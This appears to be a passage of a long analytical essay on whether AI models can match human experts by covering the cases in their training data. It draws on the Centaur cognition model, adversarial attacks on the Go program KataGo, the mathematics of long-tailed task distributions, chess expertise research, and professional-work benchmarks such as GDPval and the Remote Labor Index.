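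In one experiment, participants learn which trees grow best in each of two gardens. They press one key to plant a tree and another to reject it, then see how many points they earned. Centaur receives the instructions and a record of what the participant has seen, pressed and earned so far, and it assigns a probability to each possible next key. Its score is its loss on the key the participant pressed, so lower is better.

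Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered Centaur's input in three ways on the four tasks where it fits human behaviour best. They removed the instructions, replaced them with an order always to answer J, or removed everything except the sequence of the participant's key presses. In the first two conditions, Centaur still beat specialised psychological models on all four tasks. With only the key presses, it beat them on two. Its predictions were significantly worse in all three conditions than with the original input, so it was making some use of the removed text.

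SciTechDaily's *Did Scientists Overestimate AI's Ability to Think Like Humans?* reported that Centaur kept giving the same "correct answers" when the researchers told it to choose option A. In the paper, the instruction was to choose J, and Centaur's answers changed.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions. The J condition is weak evidence for this, because Centaur is meant to predict what the participant will do, and the record shows that the participant sometimes pressed other keys. A person asked to predict that participant's next choice might sensibly ignore the instruction too. Removing the instructions isn't decisive either, since the record of trees and points reveals most of the task. The sequence of keys is stronger evidence. It contains nothing about gardens or points, so Centaur must have used habits such as repeating or alternating choices. Xie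 and Zhu's *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* supports this reading. Centaur beat the specialised models even without any task description, but did worse than them on some other tasks once the researchers removed the history of choices.

Such habits are real features of human behaviour, and a model that picks them up predicts people better. But it may not explain how they think. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from those of people. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, whether or not a mind had produced it, and calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. That is a serious objection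 to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but it matters less to a company that only wants to predict its customers' next choice, as long as the customers keep behaving as they did in the data.

### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by occupying all its liberties, the empty points next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human.

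Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The program first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early. When the researchers blocked this trick, the program learned to make KataGo build a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

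The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million steps, which take over an hour per move even on high-end home computers. Yet the attacker played Go so badly that it lost to human amateurs.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur according to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which would be enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone.

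In the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested why it may misjudge groups that form a ring. KataGo's network passes information between neighbouring points, layer by layer. It could count a group's liberties by adding the empty points beside each stone to the total from a neighbouring stone and passing on the sum. This gives a good count for a group that branches like a tree. In a ring, the sum can travel round and include the same liberties again, so the group appears safer than it is. Wu noted that breaking the ring removes the misjudgement, even when the stones inside it remain surrounded.

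Wu estimated that such large rings matter in fewer than one game in a thousand, so a faulty count would have barely hurt KataGo's performance in training. Like Kripke's quus, the faulty count would match the correct rule in nearly all the cases anyone had tried. Wu was more than 70% confident in the general explanation, but he agreed in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, where he wrote as lightvector, that it was not proven.

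KataGo's developers added training data for the missing skill, much as a supporter of the coverage thesis would recommend. From December 2022, about one in every 1,250 of KataGo's practice games began from a position with such a ring, and they later raised the share. The original attacker won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023, even though KataGo used only 32 search steps per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 search steps per move. It still captured rings, but in a slightly different way.

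Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that more of this training still left KataGo vulnerable to new attackers. One new attacker won 56% of games against KataGo's May 2024 network, even when KataGo searched 65,536 steps per move. The team also put another copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo trained against them. The resulting network beat all the attackers from earlier rounds but lost 42% of games to the last one at 65,536 steps. They then trained a fresh attacker with less than a twentieth of the computation used to train the network. It won 81% of games when the network searched 512 steps per move, but more search helped considerably, and at 4,096 steps the attacker won only 4%.

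The new rings differed from the old ones in size, position and the stones inside them. People find these differences subtle and the new rings no harder to defend against. KataGo apparently needed separate training for each shape, unlike a person who understands why a ring is in danger.

Changing the type of network didn't help either. Wu had suspected that the weakness came partly from KataGo's design, in which information travels only between neighbouring points. Tseng and colleagues built a strong Go program around a transformer, which doesn't have this restriction, and it lost 78% of games to a ring attack. They suggest that self-play is the more likely cause, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never face an opponent who builds such positions.

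These results are weaker evidence against the coverage thesis than they first appear. Learning to resist any particular attack took little computation, and the team thinks that training on a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully secure. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. If the same is true of paid work, companies may find it much easier to fill the gaps in a model's training than to discover where they are.

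Ordinary use may not reveal the gaps. Professionals and enthusiasts had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang's team knew, none had exploited this weakness. Wu says in Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Most players need only good average performance, and the same may be true of a company that uses a model for its bookkeeping. But the worst cases matter to an insurer that uses one to approve claims, because some claimants could profit by finding the rare cases the model gets wrong and submitting them repeatedly.

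## How much of a domain must be covered

Large rings of stones matter in fewer than one Go game in a thousand, so KataGo could misjudge them and still have covered more than 99.9% of the games it was likely to play. Coverage weighs every gap in this way, by how much of the work falls into it. If a domain contains many kinds of problem and kind *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of the work, then

coverage = Σ *pᵢ*

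where the sum runs over the kinds for which the training data holds sufficiently similar solved problems. Suppose that one in a thousand of the companies an investment bank values is a mine with no ore to sell yet, and one in fifty is itself a bank. Leaving the mines out of the training data lowers coverage by 0.1 percentage points, and leaving out the banks lowers it by two.

Forethought distinguishes the coverage of data from its quantity and quality, and credits the distinction to Herbie Bradley. Increasing quantity means adding examples like those the developer already has, such as another thousand manufacturers. Improving quality means getting demonstrations of the same skills from people with more expertise, such as financial models built by senior bankers instead of first-year analysts. Widening coverage means adding examples of knowledge or skills missing from the data, such as the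 mines.

The three overlap. Forethought counts harder programming tasks as better quality, but a harder task also widens coverage if it needs a technique that the easier ones didn't, as it often does. Coverage can also shrink if the work changes but the data doesn't. Forethought expects this to happen in AI research. Today's models were trained on millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs that explain or use the transformer, whereas a technique that an AI invented next year would come with a handful of papers.

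How much of the field the bankers' 5,000 models cover depends on what counts as "sufficiently similar". They cover all of it if the standard is so loose that all valuations are alike, and none of next year's work if it is so strict that every company is unique. A useful standard lies somewhere in between.

### The lookup-table theory

In April 2026, Tom Cunningham based *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* on this kind of similarity. He proposes that a large language model (LLM) can do a task "if and only if" it has trained on similar enough tasks. Despite its name, the theory allows interpolation, since the tasks don't have to be identical.

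Cunningham starts from the premise that LLMs have more training data than people but are worse at generalising from it. They should therefore be bad at rare tasks. He sorts tasks by difficulty and by how rarely they come up in human society, and so in the training data. Rarity should predict an LLM's failures better than it predicts a person's. For example, slightly changing the rules of chess should hurt an LLM's play much more than a person's.

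A model can sometimes do a rare task by splitting it into common ones. Hardly anyone has asked for the product of 132 and 832 together with the capital of Bolivia, but each half is an ordinary question, and recent models can separate the two. Cunningham also uses the theory to explain why a model that beats another on one benchmark usually beats it on others. He suggests that the large AI companies try to cover roughly the same areas, so a task that is far from one company's data is far from the others' data too. The consistency across benchmarks is weak evidence for the theory, because it would also appear if some models were better at everything.

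"If and only if" means that models fail without similar training examples and succeed with them. A model that solved problems far from any training example would refute the first claim, and one that failed on problems very close to its training examples would refute the second. Either test requires a measure of similarity that doesn't depend on the model's score.

### Measuring similarity in advance

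Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) tried to find such a measure in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* by comparing benchmark questions with the pretraining text of several models of up to seven billion parameters. Some measures compared how often words or pairs of words occurred. Others compared numerical summaries of meaning, or used the probability that a language model assigned to the question.

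Similarity to the training data predicted accuracy well when the task stayed the same. In one test, a model had to decide whether a post came from a forum about bicycles or one about theoretical computer science. The model had trained mostly on English, and it did best on the English posts. Its accuracy gradually fell as the researchers translated more of each post into another language.

The relationship did not hold between different tasks. On a collection of varied benchmark tasks, none of the measures of closeness to the training data correlated significantly with accuracy once the researchers allowed for the number of statistical tests they had run. Models also did no better on individual questions that closely resembled a document in the pretraining data. The measures did not significantly agree with each other, so a task could be close to the training data by one measure and distant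 by another.

To illustrate what had gone wrong, the team kept the forum posts but asked the model whether each author had posted before or after noon. The text was nearly as close to the training data as before, but the model did no better than chance. Coverage depends on whether people solve two problems in the same way, which similar wording evidently doesn't guarantee.

Yauney and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the link between similarity and performance. All their benchmarks may have been so close to the training data that the remaining differences hardly mattered, and the models were small by current standards. Still, their result is a reason to be wary of explaining a model's success afterwards by pointing to something similar in its training data, since trillions of words nearly always contain something similar.

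### When two parts of a problem are interchangeable

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines two fragments of a problem as functionally equivalent if exchanging one for the other never changes the answer, regardless of how they are worded.

Imagine an accounting task with three inputs: a business, a contract and an event. The business and the contract together determine how accountants classify the revenue, and the classification and the event determine the entry in the books. A gym with annual memberships and a software company with annual subscriptions both have prepaid revenue, so a cancellation leads to the same entry for both, and so does a price rise. A learner that receives only the inputs and the final entries never sees the classification, but it can notice that the two businesses always go together.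 The paper turns this into a procedure:

1. Find two fragments that appear in the same contexts in the training data. They count as interchangeable if they share at least *k* contexts and the answers agree in every one of them.
2. Draw a point for every possible input, and join two points if they differ only by interchangeable fragments. The result is the substitution graph.
3. Mark the inputs in the training data. The *k*-coverage consists of these inputs and all others that a path in the graph connects to them.

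If the training data shows the same outcome for the gym and the software company on both cancellations and price rises, the two are interchangeable at *k* = 2. An example of what happens when the gym is sold then also covers the sale of the software company, even if the data has no example of that sale. Because the procedure uses only the training data, it can predict, before any testing, which new combinations a pattern-matching model will solve.

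The researchers tried this with small transformers and a vocabulary of 50 tokens. They filled the tables behind both steps at random, so the models had no other regularity to exploit. Accuracy on combinations outside the coverage stayed at chance, one in fifty, however long training continued. For covered combinations, it rose with the number of shared contexts. A training set of 5,000 examples was enough to cover every test combination at *k* = 1, but a single shared context did not help much. The models solved combinations with several shared contexts much sooner than those with one or two.

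A lookup table for this task would need all *n*³ combinations of *n* tokens. The team proved that a pattern matcher needs a random sample of only about *nᶜ*, where

*c* = 2.5 − 0.5/*k*

if we ignore factors that grow much more slowly. The exponent is 2.25 when the learner needs two shared contexts, and it approaches 2.5 as the learner needs more. In the experiments, it was 2.26. Doubling the number of tokens therefore multiplies the necessary data by about 4.8, while the full table grows eightfold. The share of combinations that a developer has to collect falls by about 40% with each doubling, although their number keeps rising steeply. A task with one more step had an exponent of 2.58. Increasing the models from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters did not lower these exponents.

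Some tasks are harder to learn this way because one input matters twice. Suppose the country where a company operates affects both how accountants classify its contract and how much tax it owes. Two businesses in different countries may then have the same kind of revenue and still not be interchangeable, so the learner can't apply an Irish example to a Brazilian one. When Chang and colleagues gave their transformers such a task, the models failed after the usual amount of training, even with most of the possible combinations in the data. After 36,000 passes, accuracy reached 96%, but the model had learned separate versions of the intermediate step for different values of the repeated input. Training the models to write out the intermediate step reduced the data they needed for ordinary tasks, and for the three-step task the exponent fell from 2.58 to 1.76. It helped only partly when an input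 mattered twice. Many facts in professional work matter in several ways, so this may be a more serious obstacle to coverage than the number of facts.

Real work also has regularities that the random tables lacked. A model that has learned that order doesn't affect a sum can get 832 + 132 from 132 + 832 without any shared contexts. It may also recognise a step it has learned in one place when it appears in another. Chang and colleagues treat both as separate mechanisms that can reach beyond coverage. Their framework gives Cunningham's theory the independent measure it needs, but so far only for artificial tasks in which a computer can list every input, and nobody can list every possible set of company accounts.

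### The size of the tail

Even with an agreed way to sort problems into kinds, the number of kinds a developer has to cover depends on how quickly their frequency falls. Take a domain with a million kinds of case, ranked from the commonest to the rarest. If the frequency of each kind is proportional to 1/rank, the commonest *m* kinds make up a share

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000,000)

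of the work. The denominator is about 14.4. If frequency is proportional to 1/rank² instead, we square the rank in every term.

| Commonest kinds covered | Share of work, frequency ∝ 1/rank | Share of work, frequency ∝ 1/rank² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 94% |
| 100 | 36% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 99.94% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 99.99% |
| 100,000 | 84% | over 99.99% |

In the first domain, each tenfold increase in the number of kinds covered adds only 16 percentage points to the share of work covered, and the rarest 900,000 kinds make up 16% of the work. Covering 99% of the work would take about 866,000 kinds in the first domain and about 60 in the second. Two people who agree about how models learn could therefore disagree completely about the coverage thesis because they make different assumptions about how much of the work consists of rare kinds.

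Coverage also depends on how the developer collects the examples. Suppose a model needs ten examples of a kind before it can solve new instances. A million cases drawn at random from the first domain would, on average, include ten or more examples of only the 7,000 most common kinds, which make up about 65% of the work. If the developer instead collected ten examples of each of the 100,000 most common kinds, the same million examples would cover 84%. This is the advantage of the three-step pipeline, which begins by identifying what models lack. But its operators would have to know what the rare kinds are, and the Go researchers found that looking for weaknesses took far more computation than repairing them.

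We can use a random sample to estimate roughly how much of a domain is missing from it. In a sample of *n* cases, the expected share that are the only example of their kind is Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹, where *pᵢ* is the probability that a case is of kind *i*. The chance that the next case is of a kind absent from the sample is Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ, which is almost the same. The Good–Turing estimate therefore uses the share of one-of-a-kind cases in the sample to estimate the chance that the next case is of a new kind. If 5% of the contracts in a law firm's archive are one of a kind, then about 5% of next month's contracts will be unlike anything in the archive, if the work doesn't change. The firm still has to decide which contracts are of the same kind, but it can do this before it tests any model.

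*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) contains a proof about memorising such single examples. It counts an example as memorised if a model gets it right after training on it and probably wouldn't have otherwise. A kind of case that appears once in a sample of 50,000 could make up one in 50,000 of all future cases or one in ten million. Remembering its answer is worthwhile at the first frequency and nearly useless at the second, and the learner can't tell which applies. If many kinds have the higher frequency, a learner that ignores all single examples loses a good deal of accuracy.

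Feldman calculates the error for a domain with 50,000 kinds of case, where each kind's frequency is proportional to 1/rank, and a sample of 50,000 cases. About 17% of the sampled cases are the only example of their kind. If there are ten equally common answers to choose from, the best possible learner gets about 15% of new cases wrong because their kinds are missing from the sample. A learner that doesn't memorise the single examples gets about another 7% wrong.

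The proof assumes that the learner cannot work out the answer for one kind from the others. It therefore applies to the parts of a domain made up of separate facts, such as the tax rates of different countries, and not to anything a rule could settle. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites image and text experiments that support Feldman's account, but finds it unclear how far such results extend to more typical datasets.

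Models can also combine memorised cases. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, trained networks to add up three handwritten digits, including some unfamiliar characters that each appeared only once in training. A network that processed the three images separately could add up new combinations containing two of these characters, provided it had memorised them. A network that processed all three together did much worse, and so did one whose training discouraged memorising. A thousand facts can form about half a million pairs, so a model that can combine separately memorised facts needs far fewer examples than one that must memorise every pair.

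### What frequency does to real models

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, added invented tasks to ordinary pretraining text to find out how common a task has to be before a language model learns it. Natural tasks are hard to count because they can take so many forms, but the researchers could control exactly how often their invented tasks appeared. One task was to compare two arbitrary tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was modular addition, the clock arithmetic of the grokking experiments. The frequency ranged from about a thousand examples in each batch of training text to one example every ten batches.

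The models, which had between four million and four billion parameters, learned the tasks in order of frequency. Only the larger ones learned the rare tasks, and they also answered correctly on examples left out of the training data, so they had not just memorised the training examples. In a simplified mathematical version, a network with room for *N* features keeps the *N* with the largest product of task frequency and contribution to the answers. The network therefore learns a rare task only when it has room left over from common ones.

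The team also kept the total number of examples constant but supplied them in bursts, such as 100 examples every 100 batches, and found that longer gaps between bursts led to worse results. In small models, training on other data overwrote what they had learned from one burst before the next arrived, while larger models kept enough of it to build on.

The same training data can therefore cover a problem for a large model but not for a small one. Chang and colleagues found that model size didn't affect how much data was needed, but their models trained on one task and didn't have to divide their capacity among many. Huang and colleagues add that raising the frequency of a task may be a cheaper way to teach it than enlarging the model, which would help developers who buy examples of a particular skill.

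Evidence from rare words is mixed. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested models on grammatical sentences with words of varying rarity. Every base model (one that has only been pretrained) assigned steadily lower probabilities to sentences as their words became rarer. This does not show that the models understood the grammar less well, because sentences with rare words really are less likely to occur. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) compared models trained on 10 million words with models trained on 100 million. When a word occurred equally often in both training sets, the models trained on the smaller set learned it less well on average, even though it made up a larger share of that set. The rest of the larger set must have helped, perhaps by making the words around a rare word more familiar. If professional examples behave like words, covering the common kinds of case may reduce the number of examples needed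 for each rare kind.

### Long tasks and rare steps

Most paid work consists of many steps, and the multiplication used for the conditions on a mortgage applies to these steps too. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, a task of 20 steps succeeds with probability *p*²⁰, which is 82% when each step is 99% reliable and 36% when each is 95% reliable. The calculation assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently and that the model never corrects an error.

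Cunningham uses this to explain why a given model is less likely to complete longer tasks, a well-known pattern in the work of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In a passage that he marks as unfinished, he suggests that a longer task has more steps and is therefore more likely to contain a rare one, which the model can't do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Horizons have grown rapidly, and METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

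Models can also fail at long tasks that contain no rare steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of common words, each with a number attached, and then named one word at a time. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly, but even the best had the total wrong by step 15 in half of its attempts. The models also made more errors when the researchers inserted errors into the record of their earlier answers, so the steps weren't independent. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason in writing before they answer did not, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in one go.

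These models failed at a task whose every step was familiar, so the second half of "if and only if" is too strong. The failure also shows that developers can extend the length of task a model completes without covering anything new. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

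The two explanations predict different results when a model attempts the same task repeatedly. If failures are random slips, the model should sometimes succeed and sometimes fail at nearly every task of a given length. If they come from missing skills, it should always solve some tasks and never solve others. METR usually has a model attempt each task six times. A model with an even chance on every attempt would succeed all six times on only about one task in 64, and fail all six times on about one in 64. GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours and never solved another third, far more than slips alone would produce. Its results varied on the rest.

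The way success falls with length points in the same direction. In Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that a model has a constant risk of failing for each minute of human work. A task twice as long as the 50% horizon would then succeed 25% of the time. He withdrew the proposal in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), after an analysis by Gus Hamilton found that the risk falls as a task continues. The success rate is closer to

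2^(−(*t*/*T*)^*κ*)

where *t* is the length of the task, *T* is the 50% horizon and *κ* is about 0.6 for AI models. A task of twice the horizon then succeeds about 35% of the time. For people, *κ* is about 0.37, which gives 41%.

A mixture of tasks with and without a missing skill would produce such a curve, because a model that hasn't failed in the first hours of a task is probably working on one it can do. But a growing ability to recover from errors, or a mixture of easy and difficult tasks unrelated to rarity, would also produce it. METR (2026) has stressed the need to define the distribution of tasks over which it measures performance. To test Cunningham's explanation, researchers would also have to estimate, before any model attempts a task, how rare its steps are in the training data.

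## What it means to match a human expert

METR compares models with human experts by the length of the tasks they can complete. An investment bank that wanted to replace an analyst would ask for more than that, and it could mean any of three things by "matching" the analyst:

- **Equal quality on set tasks.** The model and the analyst value the same hundred companies, and the model's valuations are as good on average.
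- **Doing the whole job.** The model also copes with the rare, awkward companies, finds out what the client wants, and notices when a case is beyond it.
- **Extending the practice.** When the rules or the markets change, the model works out how to value companies of a kind that nobody has valued before.

The coverage thesis is most convincing for set tasks, because a developer can identify them and collect solved examples. It is less convincing for the whole job, which includes many kinds of rare case, each adding little coverage. It is least convincing for extending the practice, because there are no solved problems to collect when conditions have just changed. Developers could train AI on the first few cases once human experts had solved them, but AI would then always be a little behind and would still need some experts to learn from.

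A model saves much more work if it can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Suppose it gets 95 out of 100 valuations right. A senior banker would have to check all 100 if the model presented them with equal confidence, but only five if it flagged exactly the wrong ones as uncertain.

### Patterns in an expert's memory

Human experts also learn a great deal from cases, as psychologists found by studying chess players. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) tested three players, ranging from a master to a novice, on a task from the psychologist Adriaan de Groot. The players looked at a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it from memory.

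When the positions came from real games, masters could put back nearly all the pieces from memory, good amateurs about half, and novices about eight. When researchers put the same pieces on random squares, players at every level could put back only three or four on average. So the masters did better on real positions because they recognised familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, and not simply because they had better memories. A novice had to remember each piece separately. Chase and Simon identified the chunks from the pauses players made while rebuilding a position.

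The usual estimate is that a chess master has stored about 50,000 chunks, or familiar patterns of pieces, although some critics think this is too high. Someone who practised for 10,000 hours would have to learn five an hour. Later experiments suggested that players learn these patterns on particular squares. Players found it harder to recall mirror-image positions, even though the pieces still attacked and defended each other in the same way.

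Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon slightly corrected the result for random positions. In their combined analysis of earlier experiments, described in the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo*, experts kept a slight advantage even with these positions. A few small, familiar groups of pieces appear by chance, and experts can use them. This fits the idea that experts rely on stored patterns.

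Recalling a position is different from playing it well, but de Groot found that world-class players noticed promising moves much sooner than weaker experts did, without considering many more moves. According to *Templates in Chess Memory* (1996), recognition explains how skilled players can play well in very fast games, which leave little time to look ahead. With more time, they also search selectively through possible continuations and play better.

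McKinsey's *Strategic decisions* notes that Gary Klein studied similar abilities in firefighting and intensive care, where people have to decide quickly. He found that experienced fire commanders seldom compare several plans. They recognise what kind of fire they are facing, think of the usual response and imagine carrying it out. If they foresee a problem, they adjust the plan or consider another. Collins, in *Expertise*, also cites firefighting and chess as fields with considerable evidence that recognising patterns helps experts make good decisions.

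Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of judgement, was much more sceptical about expert intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), he and Klein concluded that whether people can trust it depends on how predictable the environment is and how much opportunity the expert has had to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report a broad consensus that intuitive expertise exists, but only under conditions that researchers can specify.

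The same conditions matter for coverage. Training on solved problems helps only if similar problems tend to have similar answers and the developer has enough solved problems. In a field where outcomes are nearly random, a model could easily match the experts and still perform poorly.

This research supports the coverage thesis in one respect. If much of a master's skill consists of tens of thousands of stored patterns, a model that stores more patterns might match the master without learning any general rules. A model can also train on far more cases than a person sees in a career.

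One reply is that people become experts after far fewer cases than models need, so they must be getting more out of each case. Another is that experts can fall back on causal knowledge when no pattern fits. A fire commander can use some knowledge of how fire spreads to imagine how a plan will turn out, even in a building unlike any they have seen. Recall experiments provide little evidence about this ability, because they test what players remember rather than how they deal with something new.

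### Routine and adaptive experts

Not all human experts have this causal knowledge. Hatano and Inagaki (1984), in *Two Courses of Expertise*, distinguish routine experts, who carry out a procedure quickly and accurately, from adaptive experts, who also understand why it works. They suggest that people show this understanding when they can explain the procedure, tell which variations of it would work, or change it to suit new conditions.

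Their examples come from growing plants. A traditional farmer has to deal with unusual weather, disease and differences between individual plants. Through years of adjusting to them, the farmer learns how the plants grow and can advise others when something goes wrong. An amateur gardener may grow African violets just as successfully in a greenhouse that controls temperature and humidity, without knowing what the flowers need or what is in the fertiliser. The gardener would struggle if the greenhouse broke down.

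Routine expertise can still be impressive. Hatano and Inagaki describe abacus masters who calculate on an imagined abacus and can repeat 15 digits forwards or backwards, although their memory for letters is ordinary. Schoolchildren who had abacus lessons apparently transferred part of the skill to written sums, becoming faster and more accurate at them. But the lessons did not improve their understanding of why they carried a digit to the next column.

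Hatano and Inagaki suggest that people are more likely to become adaptive experts if conditions vary, if they are free to experiment, and if those around them value understanding. They admit that they had little evidence for this, but the suggestion about varying conditions fits the simulated solar systems, where every orbit was an ellipse and the transformer did not need to learn about forces. Hatano and Inagaki also thought that rewards for correct answers discourage people from experimenting. RLVR also rewards correct answers, but their explanation concerns human motives and may not apply to a model.

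Many paid experts probably work in predictable conditions, like those in the greenhouse, most of the time. An accountant who prepares similar tax returns every year may rarely need to know the reasons behind the rules. A model needs only routine expertise to match that accountant on an ordinary return, but it would also have to cope with the bad years to replace the farmer.

### Blind comparisons in 44 occupations

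OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of models on set professional tasks graded in blind comparisons by people who do the same work. The researchers began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. In each sector, they selected the occupations with the highest total wages among those in which at least 60% of the work is digital. A language model judged which tasks were digital. People in the 44 selected occupations, which include financial analysts, lawyers and nurses, together earn about $3 trillion a year.

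Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks include writing legal memos, building spreadsheets and making slides, and take a professional seven hours on average. For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour.

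In the original tests, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, produced work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with better work in 60% of comparisons and equally good work in another 14% (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*).

A score of 100% is not the human level on this scale. Two equally good professionals would each win as often as they lost. If a share *t* of their comparisons ended in a tie, each would match or beat the other with probability

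(1 + *t*)/2

With 14% ties, parity is 57%, so GPT-5.2 Pro was well above parity on these tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 was slightly below it, since it scored under the 50% that parity would require even with no ties.

These percentages don't measure how bad the losing work was. A clumsy layout and an invented figure each count as one loss, although the invented figure could cost a client a lot of money. The graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so many choices were close or a matter of taste.

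GDPval also leaves out much of an expert's job. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that rely heavily on tacit knowledge, conversation with other people or a company's own software. Each prompt contains all the necessary context, whereas an employee often has to find out what the task is. When the researchers removed some of that context, the models did worse.

A larger study suggests that progress on such tasks has been broad. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government database of occupations. They found that models had mostly improved gradually across many tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas. Covering skills one at a time might produce such jumps, but a company could also produce gradual progress by covering hundreds at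 once.

### Complete freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) reported a very different result. The benchmark contains 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, each with the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. The projects include architectural drawings, product animations, music and data analysis. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work, and whether it met the brief as well as the freelancer's version. The best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

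| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | Written by experts, based on their work | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Typical results | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | Drawings, 3D models, video and audio |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

The length of the projects does not seem to explain the gap. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026) reports that success rates on the index were no lower on projects that take people longer. Models took minutes to complete some digital art and programming work that would have taken a person hours, but they failed to transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

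The kind of work explains more. Language models are generally better at text than at pictures, sound and three-dimensional objects, which make up most of the index. Many projects also require several files that are consistent with each other. For example, a 3D model of a house has to look right from every side and match the floor plan. One serious inconsistency can make the whole project unacceptable, much as one unusual condition could stop the mortgage company from approving a loan automatically.

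A bathroom redesign project shows why judging such work takes time. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge who looked only at the picture might have accepted it. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge for the whole index, the judge gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.3%. Brand and Burnham similarly question how far GDPval's graders thought like paying customers and how far they went by appearances.

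The early tests of the index may also have understated what models could do. Brand and Burnham report that the agents originally had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their work. Some of the later improvement therefore came from these changes.

The scores have since risen quickly. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led the 10 November ranking with 41.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%. Claude Fable 5.1 was at 17.9%, less than half its successor's score. Anthropic may have trained the newer version on more work of this kind, as in the three-step pipeline, or it may have built a better model. The researchers keep 230 of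 the projects private, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers, but a developer could still buy similar projects from other freelancers.

A score of 41.3% on complete projects is much closer to human performance than anyone would have expected from the original 2.5%. A second competent freelancer probably wouldn't match the first on every project either. But the index leaves out client conversations and work that takes months, so it doesn't measure even a freelancer's whole job.

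The research organisation Epoch AI has tried to test models on something closer to a whole job by giving them its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use the organisation's tools, as its employees do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the grading criteria on average. This is not the share of tasks they finished, because work that meets two-thirds of the criteria may still be unusable.

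### Research questions without a published answer

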